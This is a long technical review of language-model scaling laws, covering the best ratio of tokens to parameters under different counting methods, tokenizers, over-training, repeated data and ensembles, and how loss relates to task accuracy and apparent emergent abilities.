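The table shows how the exponent changes with each successive correction on two collections of web text. The last column gives the range of best ratios across the budgets tested on the second collection, RefinedWeb.

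| Setup in Porian and colleagues | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the older study | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1,536 to 8 |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 232 to 9 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50 to 7 |
| Learning-rate decline matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 39 to 10 |
| Settings tuned, constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 | 16 to 14 |

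Counting the output layer accounts for about 40% to 50% of the total change, and warmup for about 30%. Tuning and the schedule, which has a small effect, account for the rest. The final setup gives a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's when extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget.

Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour that ratio. They think a large effect is unlikely. In small models, the old settings had already favoured high ratios, so separate tuning for those ratios would probably add little. Their settings also worked on OpenWebText2, although they had tuned them only on RefinedWeb.

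Pearce and Song attribute more of the discrepancy to the missing parameters, partly because they start from a different exponent. Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then reduced it to 0.73 with a formula that corrected for batch size. Pearce and Song explain the 0.73, while Porian and colleagues explain the 0.88. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the old parameter count and the long warmup, they got 0.72, so Kaplan and colleagues' batch-size correction had roughly the same effect as tuning. It is still unclear how much warmup adds to the effect of miscounting. Pearce and Song reach about 0.74 without warmup, but their simulation includes much smaller models, for which the omitted parameters matter most.

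### Why the error was hard to see

The older rule fitted its own data very well. In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, the power law for model size explained 99.8% to 99.9% of the variation on a logarithmic scale, at least as much as in the corrected version. A systematic error that shrinks steadily with model size can change the slope of the line while leaving the points nearly straight.

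The problem was also hard to detect from the curve of loss against compute. Long warmups and large batches made the small models' losses too high, while leaving the output layer out of the count made their compute look too low. These errors nearly cancelled, so the curves before and after the corrections almost coincide. A developer could therefore have predicted the best model's loss at a given compute budget fairly well but still chosen the wrong model size.

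All these faults fade as models grow, but extrapolating from small runs still biases the recommendations for large budgets. Although the training objective was next-token loss throughout, changes in counting and training settings raised the recommended ratio for GPT-3's budget about 40-fold, from 0.5 to 21 tokens per parameter. The jump is similar when the model size is fixed instead of the budget. For 175 billion parameters, the rule of Kaplan and colleagues implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 3.85 × 10²⁴, or 27 times as much.

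## Does the 20-token rule hold across datasets and budgets?

Since 2022, several teams have re-estimated the best ratio using other text, other tokenizers and denser grids of runs. At around 10²¹ FLOP, their estimates range from roughly 10 to 250 tokens per parameter, and the teams disagree about whether the best ratio rises or falls with compute. Four analyses of a single set of runs cover nearly all of this range, so most of the spread does not come from differences between datasets.

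### When parameters and data interact

Because the additive formula keeps model size and data in separate terms, it implies that doubling a model's parameters lowers the loss by the same amount however much text the model reads. Videau and colleagues, at Meta, challenged this assumption and proposed a formula they call Skaling:

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is the additive formula. If k is below 1, size and data reinforce each other. With k fitted to one large set of runs, doubling a model from 1 to 2 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.033 when it trains on 20 billion tokens and by 0.043 when it trains on 200 billion. The additive fit to the same runs gives 0.030 in both cases.

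They also looked for the interaction without assuming a formula, by fitting small curved patches to neighbouring runs and estimating the slopes. Under any additive formula, the benefit of an extra parameter does not depend on D, so the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero. They found it was nonzero everywhere on the grid and mostly negative, so enlarging both together usually helps more than the sum of the separate gains. The effect is modest, since the benefit of an extra parameter shrinks with model size as N^−1.3 but grows with data only as D^0.13. The additive formula is therefore accurate in the middle of a grid but inaccurate at the corners, where small models are trained on a lot of text or large ones on little.

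The researchers fitted both formulas to Meta's own grid and to 404 runs known as Farseer, which Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) published with *Predictable Scale*. The Farseer models have 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and were trained on 1 to 512 billion tokens. The fitted k was 0.41 to 0.45 on Farseer and 0.31 on Meta's grid. The table gives the average error in predicted loss on runs left out of the fit.

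| Runs left out | Farseer, additive | Farseer, Skaling | Meta, additive | Meta, Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77% | 0.41% | 0.81% | 0.33% |
| Larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| More data | 1.98% | 0.88% | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Much larger in both | 2.46% | 2.31% | 5.17% | 0.70% |

The bottom row is based on only seven Farseer runs and three Meta runs. In a separate test, the researchers grouped Farseer runs by tokens per parameter and predicted the 112 runs that used the most compute from those that used less. Skaling's average error was 0.60%, compared with 2.34% for the additive formula.

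Part of this advantage depends on the fitting method. When Videau and colleagues fitted the differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels E, the additive formula's error on the seven distant Farseer runs dropped to 0.79%, compared with 1.55% for Skaling. On Meta's grid, Skaling remained much more accurate. On the original Chinchilla runs, k was 0.77 and the two formulas were about equally accurate. The team suggests that k varies partly because some groups tuned their runs better than others, since poor tuning can distort the apparent interaction.

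The exponent k does not directly affect the best ratio, because raising the bracket to a power changes the loss but not where its minimum falls for a given budget. The recommended ratio changes only because letting k vary in the fit changes the fitted values of A, B, α and β.

### One set of runs, four answers

Li, Zheng and colleagues trained about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million GPU-hours. In their formula, which has nine constants, the data exponent depends on model size, falling from about 0.42 at 200 million parameters to 0.21 at 6 billion. They conclude that the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute, and that 20 is right only between about 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP.

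They point out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 were trained at higher ratios. This is weak evidence that the compute-optimal ratio rises, because developers often train past that point to get a model that is cheaper to run. The constants they print do not clearly show the rise either. The constants give about 11 tokens per parameter at both 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, and 14 at 10²². At 10²⁴, they give no best size, because the predicted loss keeps falling as the model grows. The printed constants are rounded, but the problem also lies in the formula, whose size term has no floor above zero.

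From the same runs, Videau and colleagues infer that the ratio falls with compute as C^−0.11. Two estimates from the slopes of the loss surface, without a scaling formula, gave exponents of −0.14 and −0.15. The additive formula gave +0.03, which means a nearly constant ratio.

*Neural Scaling Universality* argues that the ratio of tokens to parameters should not change with compute, because the exponents for size and data are both one third. It attributes the data exponent to the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As predictions become more confident, the signal for improving them fades, so the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time. For size, it argues that one part of the reducible loss is inversely proportional to the network's width and another to its depth. The parameter count N grows as width squared times depth, so if width and depth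 grow together, each grows as the cube root of N and the reducible loss falls as the inverse cube root of N.

If both exponents are one third, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)³ at every budget. For the Farseer runs, this gives 21.3, with a standard error of 0.5, but the fit leaves out the 80 runs with the highest loss, a fifth of the total. When the researchers let the exponents vary, they got 0.30 for size and 0.349 for data, each with a standard error of about 0.01. They call this broadly consistent with one third, but the size exponent is about three standard errors below that. Taken at face value, these exponents imply that the best ratio falls by about 40% when compute grows a thousandfold.

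| Analysis of the Farseer runs | Best ratio near 10²¹ FLOP | As compute grows |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Zheng and colleagues | about 20 as stated, 11 from printed constants | rises |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | 21 | stays constant |
| Videau and colleagues, Skaling | about 90 | falls |
| Videau and colleagues, additive | about 250 | rises slightly |

The last two values are approximate because they come from rounded constants, but rounding is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. One possible reason is that the analyses used different losses. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the fitted formulas give a loss of 0.53 for Li, Zheng and colleagues, about 1.0 for Videau and colleagues, and 2.2 for the universality paper. If only the units differed, a larger run should lower all three by the same percentage, but with 6 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens they fall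 by 15%, 21% and 13%. Videau and colleagues therefore seem to have used scores from different text or a different measure, which could change the best ratio.

How parameters are counted may explain the downward trend. Li, Zheng and colleagues leave the embedding out of N, which Pearce and Song showed can make the best ratio appear to fall as models grow. A rough estimate of the effect can be made by assuming that the loss depends on total parameters, both exponents are 0.35, the true best ratio is 20, and each network is 64 times as wide as it is deep. Leaving out one embedding layer for the 65,536-token vocabulary then makes the best ratio look like 45 at 200 million parameters and 22 at 6.4 billion. The apparent ratio falls roughly as C^−0.12, close to the trend Videau and colleagues report. If they also left out the embedding, some or all of their trend could be an artefact that would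 fade at larger sizes.

### How large is the gap at frontier scale?

Videau and colleagues give three inconsistent figures for the disagreement between Skaling and the additive formula. They put it at 100-fold at frontier compute, and later at roughly tenfold one order of magnitude beyond the data. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an appendix gives about 380 tokens per parameter under the additive formula and 20 to 40 under Skaling and the formula-free estimates, a factor of about 10 to 19.

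The appendix figures are the most reliable. The printed constants give about 450 and 34, a 13-fold difference. At the fitted rates, the gap would reach 100-fold only well past 10³⁰ FLOP. A budget of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is nearly 5,000 times the largest run in the Farseer grid, not one order of magnitude beyond the data.

If Skaling is right, even a 13-fold difference would lead a developer who followed the additive formula at that budget to waste about two fifths of the compute.

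On Meta's own grid, however, the trend reverses because α is larger than β. Skaling's ratio rises with compute, from about 27 tokens per parameter at 10¹⁹ FLOP to 38 at 10²¹ and 79 at 2 × 10²⁵. The additive formula gives 19 at 10²¹ and 30 at 2 × 10²⁵, so here it recommends less data than Skaling. Videau and colleagues accept that the direction depends on the data and the architecture. Outside ordinary text, *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) reports a falling ratio, though only for budgets between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ FLOP.

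Fixed exponents would determine how the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with budget, but not the ratio itself. *Neural Scaling Universality* gets 36 tokens per parameter for the Chinchilla runs when it fits width and depth separately, while its fit to total model size implies about 24. For Pythia, a family of eight open models, it gets 60, with a standard error of 38. The recommended ratio depends on the cube of the coefficient ratio B/A, so overestimating B/A by 10% makes the recommended ratio a third too high.

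### Bytes or tokens?

The amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer that treats every character as a token produces several times as many tokens from the same page as one with a large vocabulary of whole words. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) asked whether the best ratio of training data to model size stays constant when the data is counted in tokens or in bytes, the units computers use to store text. A plain English letter takes one byte.

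They trained 988 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters on budgets from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. These models grouped bytes into segments instead of using a fixed vocabulary, starting a new segment wherever the next byte was hard to predict. By changing the threshold for "hard to predict", the researchers could set the average segment length anywhere from 1 to 12 bytes without changing the number of parameters. They then trained 320 models with ordinary tokenizers. They measured loss per byte to compare models across tokenizers.

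For English, the best ratio was close to 60 bytes per parameter at every segment length. The number of tokens per parameter therefore depends on the tokenizer:

| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Tokens per parameter at 60 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.01 | 59 |
| Llama 3 | 4.57 | 13 |
| SuperBPE, which allows tokens of several words | 6.16 | 10 |

If each token holds twice as many bytes, processing the same text takes half the compute. The best use of the saved compute turned out to be an almost equal split between model size and data, with about 1.4 times the parameters and 1.4 times the bytes of text. The number of bytes per parameter then stays roughly the same, while the number of tokens per parameter halves. A developer who switches tokenizers but keeps to 20 tokens per parameter therefore unintentionally changes the amount of text per parameter. With the Llama 3 tokenizer,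 for example, 20 tokens come to 91 bytes.

The ratio also changed little with compute. In the models without a fixed vocabulary, it fell as C^−0.05, about 30% over a thousandfold increase in compute. In those with ordinary tokenizers, it showed no clear trend. But all runs used the same learning rate and batch size, and Limisiewicz and colleagues left the vocabulary layers out of the parameter count. Both choices can bias results for small models more than for large ones.

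Measuring data in bytes doesn't give a universal ratio either. In models trained on a single language at 10²⁰ FLOP, the best ratio was 58 bytes per parameter for French, 62 for English, 76 for Arabic and 96 for Russian and Hindi. Some of this variation comes from how computers store each script, because the same content takes about twice as many bytes in Russian as in English. To isolate that effect, the researchers inserted a meaningless extra byte between the bytes of English text, which doubled its length without adding information. The best ratio rose from 62 to 91. It would have stayed at 62 if only bytes mattered and doubled to 124 if only information did, so neither fully accounts for the differences. In models trained on several languages together, the best ratios converged.

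### Better text

Text quality should also change the best ratio, since a model may learn more from carefully filtered tokens than from the same number of raw web-crawl tokens. If each filtered token is equivalent to q unfiltered ones, the data term in the additive formula becomes B / (qD)^β. When α and β are equal, the best ratio falls by a factor of q. With q = 2, a rule of 20 tokens per parameter becomes 10, and the best model for a fixed budget is 1.4 times larger and trained on 1.4 times fewer tokens.

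Filtering can also remove text that small models find especially hard, which shrinks the size term too and pushes the best ratio back up. If filtering only makes the text more predictable for every model, it lowers E and leaves the ratio unchanged. Researchers therefore can't tell from a lower loss after filtering which way the ratio has moved. They would have to vary both model size and the amount of data for each version of the text, and score all the models on the same test set.

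Comparisons between published grids cannot isolate the effect of data quality. The main Farseer training set is about 80% English web text, while Meta's is 60% web text, 30% code and 10% mathematics, and the two grids also differ in tokenizer and tuning. Li, Zheng and colleagues trained a second set of models on a mix with its web text split between English and Chinese. Refitted to those runs, their formula predicted the loss of held-out models with 3.2 billion parameters to within 0.1%. This supports the formula's shape on different text but does not show whether cleaner text changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters. They credit Besiroglu and colleagues with showing that the ratio is sensitive to data quality, but that study did not vary the text.

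### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model, unlike a dense one, contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore has two sizes. The total number of parameters determines how much memory it needs, and the number of active parameters, those that process a given token, determines the compute.

A model with 100 billion total parameters, 10 billion of them active, that is trained on 2 trillion tokens has 20 tokens per total parameter and 200 per active parameter. Its training compute is about 6 × 10 billion × 2 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and using the total count in 6ND would overstate this tenfold. The 20-token rule is ambiguous for this model, since it gives 200 billion tokens for the active count and 2 trillion for the total.

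If all the models in a family activate the same share of their parameters, either the total or the active parameter count works. Switching counts changes the coefficient A but not the exponents, and the best ratios of tokens to parameters differ by a constant factor, which is ten in this example. If the share varies, no single factor converts one count to the other. Adding experts can lower the loss with almost no extra compute per token, so the loss depends on both counts and the formula needs a third variable.

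*Neural Scaling Universality* predicts that its fixed exponents also hold for mixture-of-experts models but does not test this, and Limisiewicz and colleagues leave these models to future work. Neither the 20-token rule nor its equivalent of 60 bytes per parameter can therefore be assumed to apply to these models, whether one counts all their parameters or only those active for each token. Before comparing such a model's tokens per parameter with a dense model's, a reader needs to know which parameters were counted.

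## What if the model is kept small or the data run out?

The compute-optimal split does not account for the cost of running a model after training, and it assumes that developers can always find more text. Developers who expect heavy use often over-train, which means training a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal. If they don't have enough text, they have to repeat it or make more.

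### The price of a smaller model

With the constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens give a size term of 0.081 and a data term of 0.075, so the loss is 0.157 above the floor. Halving the model multiplies the size term by 2^0.348, which raises it to 0.104. To keep the loss unchanged, the data term has to fall to 0.053, which takes 2.6 times as much text. Training compute rises by 30%, because half the parameters process 2.6 times the tokens.

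The table extends this to other sizes, all with the same predicted loss. The last column shows how many tokens the model has to process in use before its lower compute per token makes up for the extra training compute. This assumes 2 operations per parameter for each token in use and 6 in training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Use needed to break even with 70 billion |
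|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | – |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 1.06 | 0.9 trillion tokens |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 2.5 trillion tokens |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 312 | 2.0 | 6.5 trillion tokens |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 810 | 3.3 | 14 trillion tokens |
| 15 billion | 76 trillion | 5,100 | 12 | 57 trillion tokens |

Below about 11 billion parameters, the size term alone exceeds 0.157, so no amount of text gives the same loss. A similar limit applies at every scale. When the two exponents are nearly equal, each term makes up about half of the reducible loss at the optimum. The size term can then at most double, so the model can shrink at most roughly sevenfold.

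The lower rows are rough estimates, because the additive formula is least reliable when size and data are far out of balance. In tests by Videau and colleagues, its errors in such cases reached several percent of the loss. By comparison, halving Chinchilla's size without adding data raises the predicted loss by only about 1%. Their alternative formula, Skaling, also implies a smallest workable size.

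### Adding expected use to the budget

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, asked which model reaches a given loss with the least compute over its lifetime. They minimized

6ND + 2N × D_use

where D_use is the number of tokens the model will process in use, counting both prompts and answers. Setting the derivatives to zero along an equal-loss curve gives the condition

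(αA / N^α) / (βB / D^β) = 1 + D_use / (3D)

If the model is never used after training, the right-hand side is 1, as in the compute-optimal split. If the model processes three times as many tokens in use as it did in training, the right-hand side is 2. The best model is then small enough that 1% more parameters would lower the loss twice as much as 1% more training tokens.

Under the refitted constants, the model size that reaches Chinchilla's loss with the least compute for training and use combined is 50 billion parameters at about 2.1 trillion tokens of use, and 35 billion at about 9.4 trillion. The 35-billion model takes the same total compute as the 70-billion model at 2.5 trillion tokens of use, but a size in between takes less than either. At 9.4 trillion tokens, the 35-billion model takes a quarter less total compute than the 70-billion one.

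No closed formula gives the best N and D, so Sardana and colleagues solved for them numerically. To match the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters that will process 10 trillion tokens in use, they recommend 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the training data, which saves 28% of the compute. They used the original Chinchilla constants, which make long training look optimal even before use is counted. With the refitted constants, the best choice would be about 12 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion training tokens, and the saving would be about 43%.

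The number of operations is also a poor guide to cost. A processor may reach only 1% of its peak speed when generating text, compared with about 50% in training, because a model produces its answer one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues estimate that for 2 trillion tokens of use, or about 7 billion requests, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model needs only 1.3% more operations than the alternative that needs the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one. These calculations require the developer to know the demand before training. They also assume that equally good models attract equal demand, although a smaller, faster one may attract more.

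### Evidence from over-trained models

If the exponents for size and data are equal, the usual formula can be rewritten in terms of compute C and the ratio M = D / N. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, give it as

L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) C^−η

where η is half the common exponent. For any fixed ratio, the reducible loss falls as the same power of compute, and over-training only shifts the line upwards. The extra compute is therefore a constant factor at every scale. With a common exponent of 0.35 and a best ratio of 20, training at 640 tokens per parameter takes 2.7 times the compute for the same loss.

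Gadre and colleagues tested this with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. The lines were close to parallel, except that results at a ratio of 5 were unreliable. They also fitted the formula to five small runs, four at a ratio of 20 and one at 320. It predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, although that run took 300 times as much compute as the five together.

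Sardana and colleagues went further, training 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at 1,000 for larger ones. They take this as evidence against Harm de Vries's proposal that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size can never match its loss. But a formula with a smallest workable size also predicts that loss will keep falling. For a 150-million-parameter model, the refitted constants imply a drop of about 0.10 between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, with another 0.07 possible from more data.

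Curves fitted to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of further data, which is the more worrying result for planners. None of the fits described the longest runs of the smallest model well. Gadre and colleagues may have avoided this by including one heavily over-trained run in their fit and testing only up to 640 tokens per parameter. With the constants that Sardana and colleagues obtained from all their runs, halving a model of Chinchilla's size would take about four times the data instead of 2.6 times. Those runs stopped at 6 billion parameters and used different text, so the figure only indicates how uncertain the extra data needed is.

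Developers have nevertheless moved to very high ratios for small models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Gemma 7B (2024) | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 857 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 889 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |

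Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, describe the ratios for Llama 2 and the two Gemma models as multiples of the recommended ratio, but the figures are actually tokens per parameter. These models therefore exceed the recommended 20 tokens per parameter by factors of about 14 to 44. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, say that models meant to need little compute to run are now typically trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

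Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on 0.64 trillion tokens would reach the same loss as Llama 3 8B with less than a fifth of the training compute. Llama 3 8B needs less compute per token when it is run, but it would have to process about 11 trillion tokens to make up for its extra training compute. These numbers only indicate the order of magnitude, because Meta's training text and methods differ from Chinchilla's.

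### Sampling several answers

Some applications generate many answers to the same question and keep one that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A smaller model has a lower p but can make more attempts for the same money.

Roberts and colleagues include this in the scaling law by adding a term G / k^γ to the usual formula for the loss, which they now base on the chance of at least one success in k attempts. A running budget of C_run operations per token allows k = C_run / 2N attempts, so the new term becomes G (2N / C_run)^γ. This term grows with model size N, which pushes the optimum towards smaller models trained for longer. Roberts and colleagues limit the training and running budgets separately, whereas Sardana and colleagues minimized their sum.

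The experiments used 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 that the team over-trained for the purpose. The team compared two models with the same training and running budgets on LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words. A 37-million-parameter model with about 3,100 training tokens per parameter had about 27 attempts and succeeded on 49.9% of items. A 455-million-parameter model near the 20-token rule had about two attempts and succeeded on 27.3%.

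Over-trained models also scored higher on the other seven tasks, but those results are weaker evidence. On five of them, the comparison model had 901 million parameters, or only about 5 tokens per parameter at that training budget. Some scores were also tiny, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. The measure counts a question as solved if any of the model's answers is right, so the advantage is useful only where a person or program can recognise the right one. The advantage persisted after fine-tuning, though the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat, which fits other evidence that over-trained models are harder to fine-tune.

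### What repeated text is worth

These rules of thumb assume plenty of fresh text. Most languages have far too little text to train a large model, and the largest training runs in English need more and more of what is available. The obvious remedy is to train on the same text for several epochs, or passes.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced D with the amount of fresh text that the repeated text is worth:

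D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

When a model trains on the same text repeatedly, each pass adds a little less than the one before. By a fitted formula, four epochs are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, and 16 epochs are worth as much as one pass over 10.5 times as much. However often the text is repeated, the total never exceeds about 16 times.

Repeating the text for up to about four epochs gave almost the same loss as training on fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues applied the same kind of discount to parameters beyond the best number for the unique text. Extra parameters lost their value faster than extra epochs, so the researchers recommend putting somewhat more of any additional compute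 into epochs. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens, their recommended model had 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla formula gives and reached a lower loss. On tests of ordinary language, mixing in Python code could help as much as doubling the text.

Under this formula, more epochs never make a model worse, but real models eventually overfit, and their loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this, and Kim and colleagues note that the formula's fit excluded most of the overfitted runs.

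### When four epochs are too many

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text without fitting a formula. For each model size, they trained on different amounts of fresh text and found the amount that gave the same loss as a repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four to five epochs. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs. Under the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, it takes about 25 epochs at any ratio. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which reduces overfitting by shrinking the parameters slightly at every step, and this may explain part of the gap.

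The extra loss compared with fresh text, at the same model size and compute, followed

ΔL ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) N / U

in bits per byte of text, where N here includes the embedding. Repetition therefore costs more when the model is large relative to its unique text. Four epochs at a total of 20 tokens per parameter add about 0.012. The average repeated token can thus lose much of its value while the loss hardly changes, because loss falls so slowly with data in the first place. At 300 tokens per parameter, the cost of four epochs is below 0.001, too small for the experiment to detect. Small, over-trained models therefore tolerate repetition well.

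This also explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, at 2.5 tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed around 4 at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

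Repeating the text led to a higher final loss than a single pass over it in about a quarter of the repeated runs where the two could be compared. Discounting repeated tokens by a factor between zero and one can't represent this, because it can only shrink the benefit of repetition, not make it harmful. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) counts repeated tokens as fresh in the data term and adds a penalty for overfitting that grows faster than linearly with the ratio of parameters to unique text. On Chai and Xiong's grid, a penalty of this kind reduced the typical fitting error from 13% to 3%.

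Loss depends on more than token counts. In Chai and Xiong's runs, repeating each portion of the text many times in a row, instead of going through the whole text once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Results also worsened faster for code than for prose. No model in their main grid had more than 361 million parameters, so the constants may not hold for larger models.

### Fixed text and ample compute

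Kim and colleagues considered a developer with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text, for which the 20-token rule gives a model size of 10 million parameters. With ordinary settings, more epochs eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Much stronger weight decay changed this. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the usual 0.1, and with it the loss fell steadily up to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the recommended size. The fitted curve was

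L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

with N in billions. According to this curve, 1.4 billion parameters come within 0.04 of the best loss that any single model could reach on that text. The team fitted its three constants to only four model sizes, however, and the floor moved by up to 0.02 when they repeated the runs with different random starting points.

They lowered the floor further with an ensemble, averaging the predictions of separately trained models. Three models of 300 million parameters each together beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. With unlimited members, they projected a loss of 3.34, or 3.27 when they let each member overfit more. The floor therefore depends on the training method as well as the text, so a data term fitted under one method can understate how much a model could learn from the same text under another.

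Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match an ensemble in which both the size and the number of models grow without limit. That figure compares projected limits, which no finite budget can reach. Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of existing ones, gave a more practical result. A single 300-million-parameter model distilled from an eight-member ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's gain, so its users would not have to run all eight models. In a separate test, ensembles that repeated 4 billion tokens of mathematical text outperformed ordinary training on the full 73 billion. Both experiments are small by current standards, and the claim that the savings persist with much more text is an extrapolation.

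## Does a lower loss mean higher accuracy on tasks?

The exchange rates described so far either hold the loss constant or minimize it, but most people who use a model care more about whether it answers questions correctly or writes working code. For many tasks, accuracy depends almost entirely on the loss and rises as the loss falls, so roughly the same rates hold for accuracy, and the split of compute with the lowest loss also gives close to the most accurate model. However, some tasks call for a different ratio of tokens to parameters, and on others the results get worse as the loss improves.

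### From loss to accuracy in two steps

Researchers usually forecast accuracy by predicting a loss and then converting it to accuracy. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the additive formula to predict the loss, but fits it to a separate loss for each test. This task loss is the model's total loss on the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes.

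In the second step, an S-shaped curve converts the task loss, L, into accuracy:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is how far accuracy can rise above it, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise, and k sets how steep the rise is. The curve is flat at high losses, where models can only guess, and at low losses, where they get nearly everything right.

Suppose a test has four choices per question, so b is 0.25 and a is 0.75. Suppose also that L₀ is 1, k is 10, and the loss falls by 0.2 with every tenfold increase in compute.

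| Training compute | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 25.2% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 26.3% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 91.1% |

The loss falls by the same amount at each step, but accuracy rises by only 1 point in the first step and nearly 29 in the third. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the two smallest models would be indistinguishable. A developer who had trained only those two would see no trend in accuracy, even though the loss had fallen.

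The S-curve also magnifies errors in the loss where it is steep. Overestimating the loss by 4% lowers the predicted accuracy by 7 points at a loss of 1.0, but changes it by only about 1 point at a loss of 1.4. A lower task loss always means higher accuracy, so the model with the lowest task loss for a given budget is also the most accurate. But on the steep part of the curve, a poor split between parameters and tokens can lower accuracy more than you would expect from the small rise in loss.

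### Do harsh metrics create the jumps?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They wrote that such abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the reported jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers.

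If an answer has ten tokens that must all be right, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 raises that chance from 0.1% to 11%, and raising p to 0.95 raises it to 60%. With only a few model sizes to plot, this curve looks like a sudden leap. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) makes the same argument about a metric that behaves like xⁿ. A pass mark has an even stronger effect. In a toy example in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a score rises in proportion to the logarithm of scale, but a benchmark that reports only whether the score exceeds a threshold jumps from 0 to 1.

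*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the curves became smooth when Schaeffer et al. replotted the results with continuous measures such as cross-entropy. They accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

Some jumps remain even with continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) scored models saved at different points in training on two multiple-choice exams. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. All three began to improve only once the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level. A continuous measure may therefore show improvement no earlier than accuracy does. These results don't show that the models changed abruptly, because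 a probability can follow the same S-curve as accuracy and stay near 25% for just as long.

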